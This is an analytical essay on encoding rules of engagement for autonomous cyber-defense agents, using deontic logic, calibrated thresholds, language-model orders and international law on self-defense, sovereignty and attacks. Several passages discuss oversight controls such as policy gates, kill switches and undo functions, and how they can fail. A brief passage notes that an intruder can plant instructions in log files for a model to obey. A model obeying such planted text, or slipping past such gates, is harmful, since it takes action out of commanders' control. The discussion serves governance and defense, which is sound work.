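Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what an agent must, may and must not do. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed it from the 1950s on, and *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* recommends it for any system whose actual behavior can depart from its ideal behavior. It adds three operators to ordinary logic. O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, or as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* put it, "It ought to be the case that" *p*. P*p* means that *p* is permitted, and F*p* that it is forbidden. In the standard system, O is enough to define the other two:

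- F*p* = O(not *p*)
- P*p* = not O(not *p*)

Under the second definition, everything that is not forbidden is permitted. This suits the permissive US default, but the Sanremo rules have a restrictive default, and a drafter who wrote them in the standard logic would reverse it without changing any measure.

Standard deontic logic also handles exceptions poorly, so much recent work uses defeasible deontic logic. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots, and defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, rules and a priority relation between the rules. A strict rule always holds when its conditions are true, while a defeasible rule holds unless a conflicting rule blocks it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) adds the defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but can't establish one.

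With the entries suggested earlier for the server case, measure 131 B, the Sanremo Handbook's permission for network attacks, could look like this, where ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, ~> marks a defeater and > means "takes priority over":

```
r1:  network_attack(x)                     ⇒   F x
r2:  network_attack(x),
     minister_approved(x),
     denies_service(x),
     duration(x) ≤ 24 hours,
     sends_malware_orders(target(x)),
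     controlled_by_group(target(x))        ⇒   P x
r3:  on_no_strike_list(target(x))          ⇒   F x
r4:  other_users_unknown(target(x))        ~>  F x

r2 > r1,   r3 > r2
```

Rule r1 is the general prohibition, r2 is measure 131 B, and r3 protects anything on the no-strike list. Suppose the minister approves option D, which is to disable the server, and all the other conditions in r2 hold. Both r1 and r2 apply, but r2 has priority, so the program permits D. REGARD would have blocked D because r1 is more restrictive. If someone then puts the server on the no-strike list because of the clinic, r3 applies and D becomes forbidden. Logicians call such a system non-monotonic, because a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

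The defeater r4 applies when nobody has found out who else uses the server. It blocks the proof that the attack is permitted, without proving that the attack is forbidden. The general prohibition does not take effect either, because r2 still outranks it. The program therefore reaches no conclusion, and a policy gate could then ask a person. Few other formats distinguish "no" from "not established" so clearly.

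Writing orders in a logic also lets the drafters test them before anyone acts on them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) uses formal proof to derive undesirable consequences from rules that Intel had proposed for self-driving cars. A planning cell could run a similar check on draft ROE, in addition to comparing them with its list of tasks.

Some sensible orders still cause trouble. Suppose that an agent must not disable a third party's machine (*d*). If it does so anyway, it must notify the owner (*n*). If it does not, it must stay silent, because a message might alert the intruder. An officer would see no problem with these orders. Now suppose the agent disables such a machine by mistake. The standard logic then produces a contradiction:

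1. O(not *d*) and O(if not *d*, then not *n*) together give O(not *n*), so the agent must not notify the owner.
2. *d* and "if *d*, then O*n*" together give O*n*, so the agent must notify the owner.

Philosophers call this the contrary-to-duty paradox. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, it affects many systems related to the standard one. In a defeasible logic, the drafter can give the duty to notify priority over the duty to stay silent, but only if somebody first notices that the two conflict. The paradox matters for ROE because orders about what to do after a mistake are among those an agent most needs.

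The best-known plan for putting a logic like this in control of a weapon is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots in the late 2000s and named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. His abstract, quoted on FoAM's *robot ethics* page, lists four elements of the architecture. The governor suppresses unethical behavior after the robot has generated it. The other three are behaviors designed with ethical limits from the start, emotion-like functions that adapt the robot's conduct after a wrong act, and a mechanism that advises operators on who is responsible for deploying it. Arkin wrote prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the ROE as logical constraints. The governor allowed the robot to fire only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation required it, so permission alone was not enough. REGARD also sits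 between the plan and the act.

In any logic, a rule can be applied only after something else has established the facts it depends on. Arkin's governor, for example, could apply a ban on shooting civilians only after another part of the robot had established who was a civilian. In *A model to coordinate UAVs in urban environments using defeasible logic*, Lam, Thakur and colleagues simulated drones whose sensing system turned its measurements into logical statements. A separate engine reasoned from those statements, and the drones carried out its decisions. This works if the statements are about things a sensor can measure. *Traffic rule formalization for autonomous vehicle*, which encodes Queensland traffic rules in defeasible deontic logic, identifies exceptions and vague terms as two obstacles. Priorities between rules handle the exceptions, but somebody still has to choose a number or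 a test for each vague term, and in law that choice is often what the parties to a case dispute.

### Confidence thresholds

An agent rarely knows for certain that a machine is infected, so many defensive systems score each suspicion and act when the score is high enough. The US Army wants this for IRON, the agent system it is buying under Project Griffin. Under requirements the Army published in August 2026, IRON must take in alerts from many sensors, separate real threats from false alarms and, when "specified thresholds" are met, respond without waiting for an analyst, according to IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. The project came out of an exercise in which 14 companies (according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*) or 15 (according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*) worked through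 a scenario with thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks.

The requirements add other controls to the thresholds. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence needed for each level of response. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse commands already given. IRON must also open or update a service ticket for everything it does, to leave a complete audit trail. It acts only through security tools the Army already has, such as Microsoft Defender, and its commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. This list already sets many of the limits that ROE would set. The Army's call mentions isolating hosts and blocking malicious traffic, which are options A and B in the server case, and limits IRON to the Army's part of the Defense Department's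 network. That scope excludes options C and D, however confident the system is.

The kill switch can stop a pending action, and the undo function can reverse one that has already happened. The undo function matters more for fast actions, because an isolation that takes a fraction of a second is complete before anyone can reach the switch. But it reverses only the command, not its consequences, so reconnecting an isolated logistics computer does not deliver the fuel it failed to order.

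*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reports that the Army received over 100 proposals and cut them to ten, then two. The two October awards total $2.6 million, according to Harper, which is small for a military purchase. World Wide Technology, one of the winners, is working with Crogl to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said in August that the agents would respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously". What that means in practice will depend largely on the thresholds, because lowering one lets the system do more without changing any other rule.

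A threshold is useful only if the score means what it appears to mean. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that of all the alerts it scores at 90%, about 90% turn out to be real intrusions. With a calibrated score, a commander can work out the right threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real. Isolating the machine has the lower expected cost when

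*p* × (cost of leaving an intruder in) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of isolating a healthy machine),

which is the same as

*p* > (cost of isolating a healthy machine) ÷ (sum of the two costs).

If leaving an intruder in does nine times as much harm as a needless isolation, the agent should isolate a machine when the probability of an intrusion is above 10%. For a machine that handles a field hospital's supplies, a needless isolation might do nine times as much harm as the intruder, which would raise the threshold to 90%. Different responses therefore need different thresholds, and each threshold depends on a judgment about which harm is worse. Under the Army's requirements, "administrators" set these thresholds, although how much disruption to accept is a command decision.

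It is easy to confuse a detector's score with its accuracy. Suppose the logistics network has 10,000 machines, the agent checks each one 100 times a day, and 1 check in 10,000 coincides with a real intrusion. Suppose also that the detector is 99% accurate, meaning that it catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless checks. An agent that isolates a machine at every alarm would get these results in a day:

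| | Checks | Machine isolated | Machine left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real intrusion | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| No intrusion | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The agent would order about 101 false isolations for every correct one, enough to take each machine offline needlessly about once a day. Any given alarm has a 99 in 10,098 chance of being real, or just under 1%. A calibrated detector would therefore score these alarms at about 1%, and a 90% threshold would stop the agent from acting on them, but a badly calibrated detector might score them at 99%, and the agent would then act on all of them. For even half of the isolations to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless checks.

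Published figures for real detectors need the same adjustment. Microsoft tested Project Ire, a system that takes apart unknown files and classifies them as malicious or harmless, on public sets of Windows drivers. Of the files it flagged, 98% were malicious (a precision of 0.98), and it caught 83% of the malicious files (a recall of 0.83). Precision depends on the share of files that are malicious. If half of the test files were malicious, Ire would have flagged about 1.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, on a network where 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be correct. Ire also builds a chain of evidence for each verdict, and some of its evidence against advanced hacking groups was strong enough to justify automatic blocking, so an agent could require evidence of that quality before it acts.

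Calibration can also fail when conditions change. A detector tuned on peacetime traffic may give misleading scores in wartime, when both attacks and harmless traffic look different. Opponents can also exploit a known response. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that attackers may want the defender to take a particular action, or may be testing what the system does. An intruder who makes a healthy machine look infected can get the agent to shut it down.

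Even a perfect score applies only to the question the detector was built to answer. The detector may report 99.9% confidence that the rented server controls the malware, but that number contains no information about the clinic.

### Written instructions to a language model

An order to a language model can include the kinds of language that the other formats leave out. For the logistics network, the order might read: "Isolate infected machines, but keep at least one dispatch terminal running at each depot, because the brigade moves tonight. Do not affect anything outside our network. If you believe an exception is justified, ask the watch officer." Because the order explains why the terminals must keep running, a capable model could work out that a backup terminal will do, or that the restriction matters less once the brigade has left. It can also apply a word such as "minimally" without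 a definition, or notice that measure 131 C has two readings and ask which one the commander means.

A model can also learn local practice from records. *DEFENGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that helps a language model propose defensive actions by giving it a graph of earlier attacks, the alerts they caused and the tickets in which defenders recorded their response. Its developers took 56 cases from exercises between attacking and defending teams, put 32 into the graph and kept 24 for testing. Old tickets could supply some of the unwritten understanding that human units develop in training, though 24 test cases are too few to cover the rare situations that ROE exist for.

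Nobody can derive from written instructions what the model will do. Reviewers can prove which actions a set of rules in a defeasible logic permits, but they can only test written instructions by trying many situations and looking at the results, and they may have to start again after a small change in wording. The model may also misinterpret an instruction or fail to follow it, and an intruder can plant text in a log file in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction.

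For these reasons, it makes sense to put a policy gate behind the model. The model reads the full order and proposes an action, and the gate enforces the few limits that must hold even if the model is wrong. The gate also makes it easier for commanders to loosen the limits step by step, as Army Cyber Command says it is doing, because each change is a separate, dated entry that they can reverse.

However, the gate can only check actions it can recognize. REGARD is designed for requests with a verb and a target, but a language-model agent with command-line access can write a script that does 20 things at once, some of them only after it has downloaded more code. Checking only the first line would miss most of what the script does. IRON avoids much of this problem by sending every response through existing security tools, where "isolate this host" is a single command with a known meaning. This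 makes the agent less flexible, but it lets the gate check every action the agent requests.

A subtler problem arises when one of the gate's inputs is a judgment. Suppose a rule permits an action only if a field labeled "military objective" contains "yes". If the model fills in that field, the gate relies on the model's own judgment instead of checking it. The field adds protection only if its value comes from another source.

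### Encoding responses A and D

Option A in the server case, isolating the 40 infected machines, fits into a rule of the REGARD type with a threshold added:

```
source:        defense agent, logistics network
action:        isolate
scope:         any machine in the logistics inventory
               that is not on the protected list
condition:     infection score of at least 0.90;
               no more than 50 machines in one hour
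constraint:    allow with log
final action:  isolate; reconnect when an operator orders it
```

The agent can read every value in this rule. The machine's identity comes from the inventory, the score from the detector, and the number of recent isolations from the agent's own log. The rule still contains judgments, such as which machines belong on the protected list and whether the limit should be 50 or 20. But the commander can make those judgments in advance, without time pressure, because the machines are his and he can find out what each one does. If he gets the limit wrong, the damage stays mostly within his own force, and he can change the limit the next day.

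Option D needs a longer list of terms, and the agent has to get them from very different places:

| Term in the rule for D | Where the value would come from |
|---|---|
| The server's address | The agent's own traffic records |
| An outage of no more than 24 hours | A timer |
| The minister's approval | A signed message |
| The server sends the malware its orders | A detector's score |
| The group behind the malware belongs to the enemy | An intelligence report |
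| An armed conflict exists | The government's decision |
| The server is a military objective | No field |
| The expected harm to the clinic is not excessive | No field |

Software can fill in the first four rows if someone sends the minister's message. The next two depend on other people's conclusions, but those people can write them down in advance. The last two, however, depend on this server at this moment, and on facts that the agent can't see from inside the logistics network.

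Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Defeasible deontic logic has a type of rule for such definitions. A constitutive rule states what counts as what, whereas a regulative rule states what an agent must or may do. A drafter could write:

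```
contributes_effectively(x), offers_definite_advantage(x)  →  military_objective(x)
```

This is a correct summary of the definition, but it replaces one missing field with two. A threshold doesn't help either. Engineers calibrate an intrusion detector by having analysts examine the machines afterwards and count how often the alarms were right, but nobody can tell whether a server was a military objective by examining it. The nearest equivalent would be a large collection of lawyers' opinions on similar servers, and a score based on those would predict what lawyers tend to conclude from the facts they had. A language model could write a plausible opinion about the rented server, but it would base it on the same traffic records, which don't show the clinic.

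Prohibiting D is simple. REGARD needs no rule for it, and elsewhere one line refusing any action outside the defender's own addresses would be enough. The missing fields are a problem only for rules that permit D under certain conditions.

A commander who wants the agent to be able to carry out D can still fill the gap by deciding about one server in advance. His staff investigate the server, a lawyer gives an opinion, the minister approves, and an officer enters the address, the permitted effect and an expiry time in the gate. The agent then needs to check only whether its target matches the entry, which it can do in milliseconds. The entry is the result of a human judgment about particular facts, and it will not change if the hosting company moves a second clinic's records onto the server an hour later.

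## When a defender may act outside its own network

A commander who wants to add the rented server to the gate's list of approved targets first needs a legal opinion, usually written in peacetime. The law of armed conflict doesn't apply then, so the lawyer has to determine whether anything has happened that entitles his country to act on a computer in another country's territory, rather than whether the server is a military objective. An agent that responded unaided would have to determine this in seconds.

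### Hostile acts and hostile intent on a network

The US standing ROE permit self-defense in response to a hostile act or hostile intent, while international law uses the terms "use of force" and "armed attack." Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself with force if an armed attack occurs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice described armed attacks as the gravest uses of force, distinguished by their scale and effects. Many states now apply this scale-and-effects test to cyber operations. Most of them set a higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force, but the United States treats the two as the same. A US agent and an allied agent could therefore both follow their orders and still classify the same event differently.

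According to Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* agreed that a cyber operation is an armed attack if it seriously injures or kills a number of people or does significant damage to property. They also agreed that spying, data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services are not armed attacks. They disagreed about operations that hurt nobody but cripple an economy, and France has said it would count some of these as armed attacks. Stroppa also found that no state or international organization had ever publicly called a cyber operation an armed attack, not even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. A classifier trained on the cyber operations that states have called armed attacks would therefore have no positive examples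 to learn from.

A port scan falls far below the threshold. It sends connection requests to a computer to find out which of its services answer, and it damages nothing. Intruders scan networks before they break in, but so do security companies, researchers and students. An agent that treated every scan as hostile intent would constantly be acting in self-defense.

Dormant malware in a power grid is harder to classify. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, imagines an agent called Chaos that protects the government systems and critical infrastructure of state A. At a time of high tension with state B, Chaos finds B's malware, which would let B shut down power grids or open the floodgates of dams. B has not used the malware yet, so there is no hostile act, and whether there is hostile intent depends on B's plans. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring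 the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, separates "pre-positioning", which gives a state the ability to attack later, from steps that show it has committed to an attack, but the code on the machine could be identical in both cases.

States also disagree about whether they may use force before an attack begins. Rule 73 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) allows it if the attack is imminent, which the experts took to mean that the victim has reached its last feasible moment to defend itself effectively. But an agent that has found the malware can usually delete it, and Haataja points out that this makes it very difficult to show that force is necessary. The agent may have missed other copies, but it can't easily use copies it hasn't found as evidence that force is necessary.

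A wiper, which erases data or leaves computers unable to start, does visible harm once it is running, but the agent sees only part of that harm. The security log might show the same program on the same number of machines whether they run a hospital's intensive care unit or hold a training calendar. In the hospital, people may die and the wiper could amount to an armed attack, whereas the calendar can be restored from a backup.

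Deaths and ruined machines can be counted, so Stroppa goes a little too far in arguing that scale and effects are qualitative and therefore impossible to encode. But most of the figures come from outside the network, often days later, and governments have not agreed on how many deaths or ruined machines amount to an armed attack. Haataja adds that calling something an armed attack is partly a political decision, in which a government considers its relations with the other state.

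Inside its own network, an agent can block the scan, delete the malware and isolate the machines with the wiper without first deciding whether anyone has committed a hostile act. Drafters need the term "hostile act" only in the rules for response actions, and could name the technical events instead in the rules for internal defensive measures.

### Whether an intrusion breaches sovereignty

Most response actions would fall far short of force, but they might still violate the sovereignty of the country where the targeted computer is. Rule 4 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, rejected this view in 2018. He regarded sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, so an intrusion would be unlawful only if it broke one of those rules. The main ones are the bans on force and on intervention,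 which means coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself.

In Haataja's list of the positions that states had published by 2024, only the United Kingdom expressly adopted Wright's view. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Switzerland and several members of the Organization of American States treated sovereignty as a rule. A 2017 US Defense Department memorandum was close to the British position, but the United States has since moved away from it. NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyber operations also treats sovereignty as a rule, with a British reservation.

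The states that accept the rule disagree about what breaks it. France and Iran appear to count any unauthorized entry into their systems, while New Zealand does not. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, writes that under the prevailing view, the rule covers at least a permanent loss of function or damage that requires physical repair. He cites a 2012 operation against the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives.

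Suppose the agent disables the rented server for 24 hours, after which the server works normally again. If the server is in France, the French government would probably see a breach as soon as the agent got in. If it is in New Zealand, the government there might see none, and if it is in the United Kingdom, the government would ask whether anyone had been trying to coerce it. A table of countries' legal positions wouldn't be enough to guide the agent, because a host government's opinion doesn't settle the law and many governments have never published one. A drafter would do better to assume that any change to a foreign computer needs a justification.

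A state can also breach sovereignty without damaging anything, by taking over a function that belongs to another government. Schmitt gives the example of a police agent that detects criminal activity and enters a computer abroad to disable it or collect evidence. Only the country where the computer is located may enforce the law there or allow someone else to.

Whether an operation violates sovereignty does not depend on intent. Schmitt concludes that if an agent enters a foreign system only to map it but unexpectedly damages it, the state behind the agent has still violated sovereignty.

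### The legal grounds for a response action

The simplest justification is consent. If the host country agrees to an action, it does not violate that country's sovereignty. Without consent, a state can turn to three other grounds in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, completed in 2001. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies these grounds to cyber operations.

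| | Self-defense | Countermeasures | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn rules | 71 to 75 | 20 to 25 | 26 |
| Trigger | An armed attack or, on a disputed view, an imminent one | An unlawful act by another state | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest |
| Attribution | To the attacker; states dispute whether a group without state backing counts | To a state | Not needed |
| Prior notice | None, but the state must report to the UN Security Council | A demand to stop, then notice and an offer to negotiate; urgent cases may skip the notice | None |
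| Reversibility | Not required | Required as far as possible | Not required, but the action must end when the peril does |
| Use of force | Allowed | Forbidden, according to most experts | Disputed |

Self-defense allows the strongest response, but only as a last resort. O'Meara explains that if firewalls, patches or similar measures can reliably stop the attack, the victim may not use force. Any force must be aimed at the source of the attack and at military targets connected with it. This rules out a self-copying worm, because nobody can confine it to the attacker's systems. Before using force against the server in self-defense, an agent would have to establish that isolating machines (A) and blocking traffic (B) had failed or would fail.

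A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop its own unlawful act or repair the harm. It must not be a punishment, and it must end when the other state complies, so an agent would need a way to detect compliance. The target can be a system that had nothing to do with the original operation. This gives the agent more options but makes it harder to choose a target with a rule based on the source address.

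The duty to give notice seems to rule out an instant response, but Schmitt notes that the states that have addressed the issue reject a strict duty where a warning would let the other side prepare or would reveal a secret capability. Stroppa replies that even in an urgent case, the injured state must first call on the responsible state to stop. A program could easily send this demand, but the responsible state would have no chance to comply if the response followed a millisecond later.

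An agent could meet the reversibility condition by flooding a server with traffic, since the server normally recovers when the flood ends. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, regards this as generally acceptable but points out that a flood has no built-in time limit and that some of its effects outlast it. For example, an investor who cannot sell a falling stock during the flood does not get the money back when the network recovers, and a patient whom a clinic could not triage may suffer worse harm.

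Necessity looks like the most suitable legal ground for an agent, because it requires no attribution and can excuse a breach against a country that did nothing wrong. But the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. The defender also cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the situation, and ignoring a known security hole might count as contributing. A government could give its agent a list of critical systems, but Schmitt warns that necessity depends on whether the interest is essential, not whether the system is. An intrusion into a nuclear facility, for example, might not gravely affect any interest. France treats invoking necessity as a political decision for each case, which would rule out a standing pre-authorization.

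States can also respond in ways that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. Examples include blocking another country's traffic at the network's boundary and luring an intruder into a decoy system. Retorsion needs no attribution, and Stroppa thinks agents could do it without human help. She suggests that an agent might also gain access to the adversary's network but not use it until the government decides what to do. This example is risky because, under the French view, gaining access would itself violate sovereignty.

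### Who is behind an intrusion

The technical part of attribution is tracing an operation to a machine. An agent can help by recording addresses and comparing code, but the machine it finds may belong to another victim. O'Meara describes how attackers forge the addresses on their traffic, route operations through several countries, and work through botnets (networks of hijacked computers). In the server case, the trail visible from the logistics network ends at a rented machine.

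The legal part connects the people behind the operation to a state. A state is responsible for its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The evidence may be a payment, an intercepted call or an informer's report, none of which an agent will find in network traffic. The law also sets no clear standard of proof. A government could choose one, such as 95% confidence, but to calibrate the agent's scores it would need many past cases in which it is known whether a state was responsible. Such cases are scarce because states seldom admit responsibility.

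If no state is responsible for an attack, the defender cannot lawfully take countermeasures against the attackers. Self-defense may still be possible if the attack is grave enough, but the attackers are usually in some country's territory. The United States and a majority of the Tallinn experts accept force there if the host country is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but France rejects this view. An agent that followed the US view would have to judge whether the host government was willing and able to stop the attackers, preferably after someone had asked that government for help.

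According to the International Law Commission and most of the Tallinn experts, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country is responsible, however reasonable the mistake. The experts were more lenient about self-defense, where hesitation can be deadly, but Schmitt notes that the International Court of Justice seems to have taken a stricter line. A mistake about the law itself, such as where the threshold for an armed attack lies, is no excuse. Schmitt also expects states to reject the excuse that an agent was unpredictable. The less control a state has over an operation, he argues, the more reason there is to hold it responsible for its mistakes.

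### Three tests called proportionality

In self-defense, proportionality limits force to what is needed to end the attack. That may be more or less force than the attacker used, and it may be of a different kind. O'Meara adds that the operation as a whole must not do excessive harm to civilians or other states.

Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure must be "commensurate" with the injury the state has suffered, taking into account the gravity of the unlawful act and the rights involved. Anyone who cites "Article 51" in an agent's instructions should name the document, because Article 51 of the UN Charter covers self-defense.

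The leading case on proportionality is a 1978 aviation dispute between the United States and France. France had stopped a US airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way from San Francisco to Paris, and the United States threatened to bar Air France from the Paris to Los Angeles route. The arbitrators ruled that this was not "clearly disproportionate" and that such judgments could only be approximate. Margulies concludes that the injured state deserves some leeway, because a state required to match the injury exactly would always do less for fear of exceeding it.

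In an attack during an armed conflict, proportionality compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage.

An agent can't use one test of proportionality in place of another. Suppose state B slows down a customs website in state A for an hour a day, and nothing short of closing B's stock exchange for a week would make B stop. Closing the exchange would still be unlawful as a countermeasure, because it is out of proportion to a slow website. In self-defense against an armed attack, however, A could use much more force than B had used if stopping B required it. A policy gate with a single field labeled "proportionate" could accept the result of one test where another applies. The gate needs a separate field for each test, and the legal ground for acting must determine which one applies.

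### Whether the response can be automatic

The best argument for an automatic response is speed. Margulies imagines that a country called Ruritania launches an all-out cyber attack on the power grid of its neighbor Arcadia. Arcadia has no time to conduct a forensic investigation, see whether its firewalls will hold, or find out whether measures short of force would make Ruritania stop. He proposes that Arcadia test its defenses and these milder measures in advance, then set its agent to detect an all-out attack and respond at once. If Arcadia instead found Ruritanian malware in emails to power plant staff, it would have time to warn them and check the network, and immediate force would be unlawful.

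In exchange for this freedom, Margulies would require the state to map the adversary's network in advance, have a second system watch the agent, help repair any damage the agent did and regularly review the agent's performance. A state that took these precautions would get some leeway if its response went slightly too far. He describes the law as moving toward a duty to take them outside armed conflict, so a commander cannot yet rely on that leeway.

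His proposal deals well with whether milder measures would work, because Arcadia can test its own firewalls before any attack, but it doesn't address attribution. In his example everyone knows that the attacker is Ruritania, but an agent would have to find that out during the attack. A third country could launch a false flag operation, using Ruritanian computers to make the attack look like Ruritania's. If Arcadia's agent were pre-authorized to strike back, the third country could start a fight between its two rivals whenever it liked.

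Haataja also warns that automatic responses could escalate a conflict at machine speed. Suppose both countries have such agents. Arcadia's agent disables a Ruritanian server, Ruritania's agent treats this as an attack and responds, and each agent classifies its own side as the victim. Margulies would let a victim respond with somewhat more than the combined effect of the attacks against it, provided the excess is reasonable. If each response were 10% stronger than the action before it, the 25th response would be almost 11 times as strong as the first action. At one response per second, this would take less than half a minute. A cap on the total effect would stop the escalation only on the side that had the cap.

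Schmitt finds that autonomy raises few new legal problems and describes the difficulties as "dilemmas of fact, not law". This is convincing as a statement about the law, since the same rules apply whether a person or a program sends the command. But it helps engineers little, because an automatic response would leave the agent to establish the facts.

Haataja concludes that an offensive agent is easier to keep within the law than a defensive one that strikes back. A state usually builds an offensive tool for a particular operation, so it can study the target and predict the effects, whereas a defensive agent must respond to whoever attacks. This is another reason to approve each target in advance and let the agent decide only when to act. Haataja also recommends that such software erase itself after a set time and that its builders limit where it can spread.

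### The server case in a third state

Suppose the rented server is in a country that has nothing to do with the malware, and nobody yet knows who controls it. The country that owns the logistics network is at peace.

Option A (isolating the 40 machines) and option B (blocking the traffic at the boundary) take effect entirely inside the defender's own network and need none of the three grounds, even if a foreign government finds option B unfriendly. An agent can do both without knowing who the attacker is.

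Option C sends a clean-up command to infected civilian machines. Domestic law governs the machines in the defender's own country. The others may be in dozens of countries, and the agent would need a justification for each. France would probably object to the entry itself. New Zealand might not object if the command only removed malware, but an operation that looked like law enforcement could violate sovereignty even if it did no damage. The right to take countermeasures against the state behind the malware would not excuse violating these countries' rights, and necessity would be hard to argue while options A and B were protecting the logistics network.

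Option D, disabling the server, is not currently justified on any of the three grounds. Forty infected machines that still work are not an armed attack. Countermeasures require a responsible state, and nobody has identified one. Even if somebody had, countermeasures against that state would not justify breaching the host country's sovereignty. The host could itself become a lawful target of countermeasures if it knew about the server and failed to take reasonable steps against it, but somebody would first have to tell it. Necessity could excuse a breach against an innocent host, but D is not the only way to protect the network while A and B work.

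The result could change if the malware began wiping the machines during a relief operation and the agent could not block the malware's traffic without cutting the network's only link to the supply ships. The defender might then have an essential interest in grave and imminent peril, without knowing who was responsible or having time to find out. It would still have to consider how an outage would affect the host country, including the clinic's patients, about whom the agent knows nothing.

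In the original case, the defender can ask the host government for help. The hosting company could probably stop the program that controls the malware and leave the clinic's records online, which the agent couldn't guarantee from outside. The agent could draft the request and attach its traffic records within seconds, while option B keeps the malware cut off from the server until somebody answers.

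## Which cyber operations are attacks, and what may be attacked

Suppose the country that owns the logistics network is now at war with the country where the rented server is located. A force at war does not need a new legal basis each time it enters a computer on enemy territory, but each entry has to follow the law of armed conflict. Before choosing option D, disabling the server, an officer would have to know whether disabling it counts as an attack and whether the server is a lawful target.

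An "attack" here is a single act of violence against the enemy in a war that has already begun. It is different from the "armed attack" that triggers the right to self-defense. Article 49 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks to include defensive as well as offensive violence, so a purely defensive agent can carry out attacks even if its orders don't call them that.

### What depends on the word

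The rules that protect civilians apply in full only to attacks. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose a method that minimizes civilian harm, and call off the attack if the expected harm is excessive. Operations that fall short of an attack carry fewer duties. For these operations, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, mentions the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and the special protection for some things, such as medical services.

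It is less clear whether an operation below the threshold may target civilian computers on purpose. Biggio and Kastelic write that every military operation must target a military objective, but in a worked example they exempt such an operation from the rules of distinction. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* allows such operations against civilian systems if they are militarily necessary, as Bobenrieth and Watts explain in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (2024).

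The Hague Regulations of 1907 may fill part of the gap. They forbid a force to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Bobenrieth and Watts think that locking an enemy out of his own data could count as seizure, and that "imperatively" may mean that no other option would bring a similar advantage. If so, a US force that disabled the server without "attacking" it would still have to show that blocking its traffic (option B) was not enough.

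Military orders also use the word "attack" more loosely than the law does. In a 2023 US Army publication, the instruction to "attack threat data, information, and networks" includes jamming and slowing a system down. Measure 131 A of the Sanremo Handbook prohibits "computer network attacks", a phrase armed forces commonly use for any operation that disrupts a network. A language model has probably been trained on all of these uses, along with years of news reports about "cyber attacks". The word alone doesn't show which meaning the model's commander intends, so the order has to define it.

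### Which losses count as violence

Lawyers agree that a cyber operation is an attack if it is likely to kill or injure people or cause physical damage. But most real operations only stop a computer from working, and states disagree about whether these are attacks. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 of these positions mention attacks. Six require physical damage or something comparable for an operation to count as an attack, 12 define attacks more broadly, and six leave the question open.

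CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* reproduces many of the national statements. Israel has the clearest narrow position. It requires physical damage that is more than trivial and points out that lawyers have never treated electronic jamming, propaganda or economic sanctions as attacks, however disruptive. Denmark also requires physical damage. In the Czech Republic's 2024 paper, the test is whether the effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons.

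Austria takes the wider view. According to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, an operation designed to disable an enemy network may be an attack, partly because the indirect effects could undermine the whole state. In its 2025 position paper, Slovenia accepts that a loss of function may be enough if it is "sufficiently devastating in its effects". Biggio and Kastelic say Colombia's 2025 position also takes the wider view. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, goes further than Slovenia and treats any operation designed to disable a computer as an attack, whether the attacker uses explosives or code.

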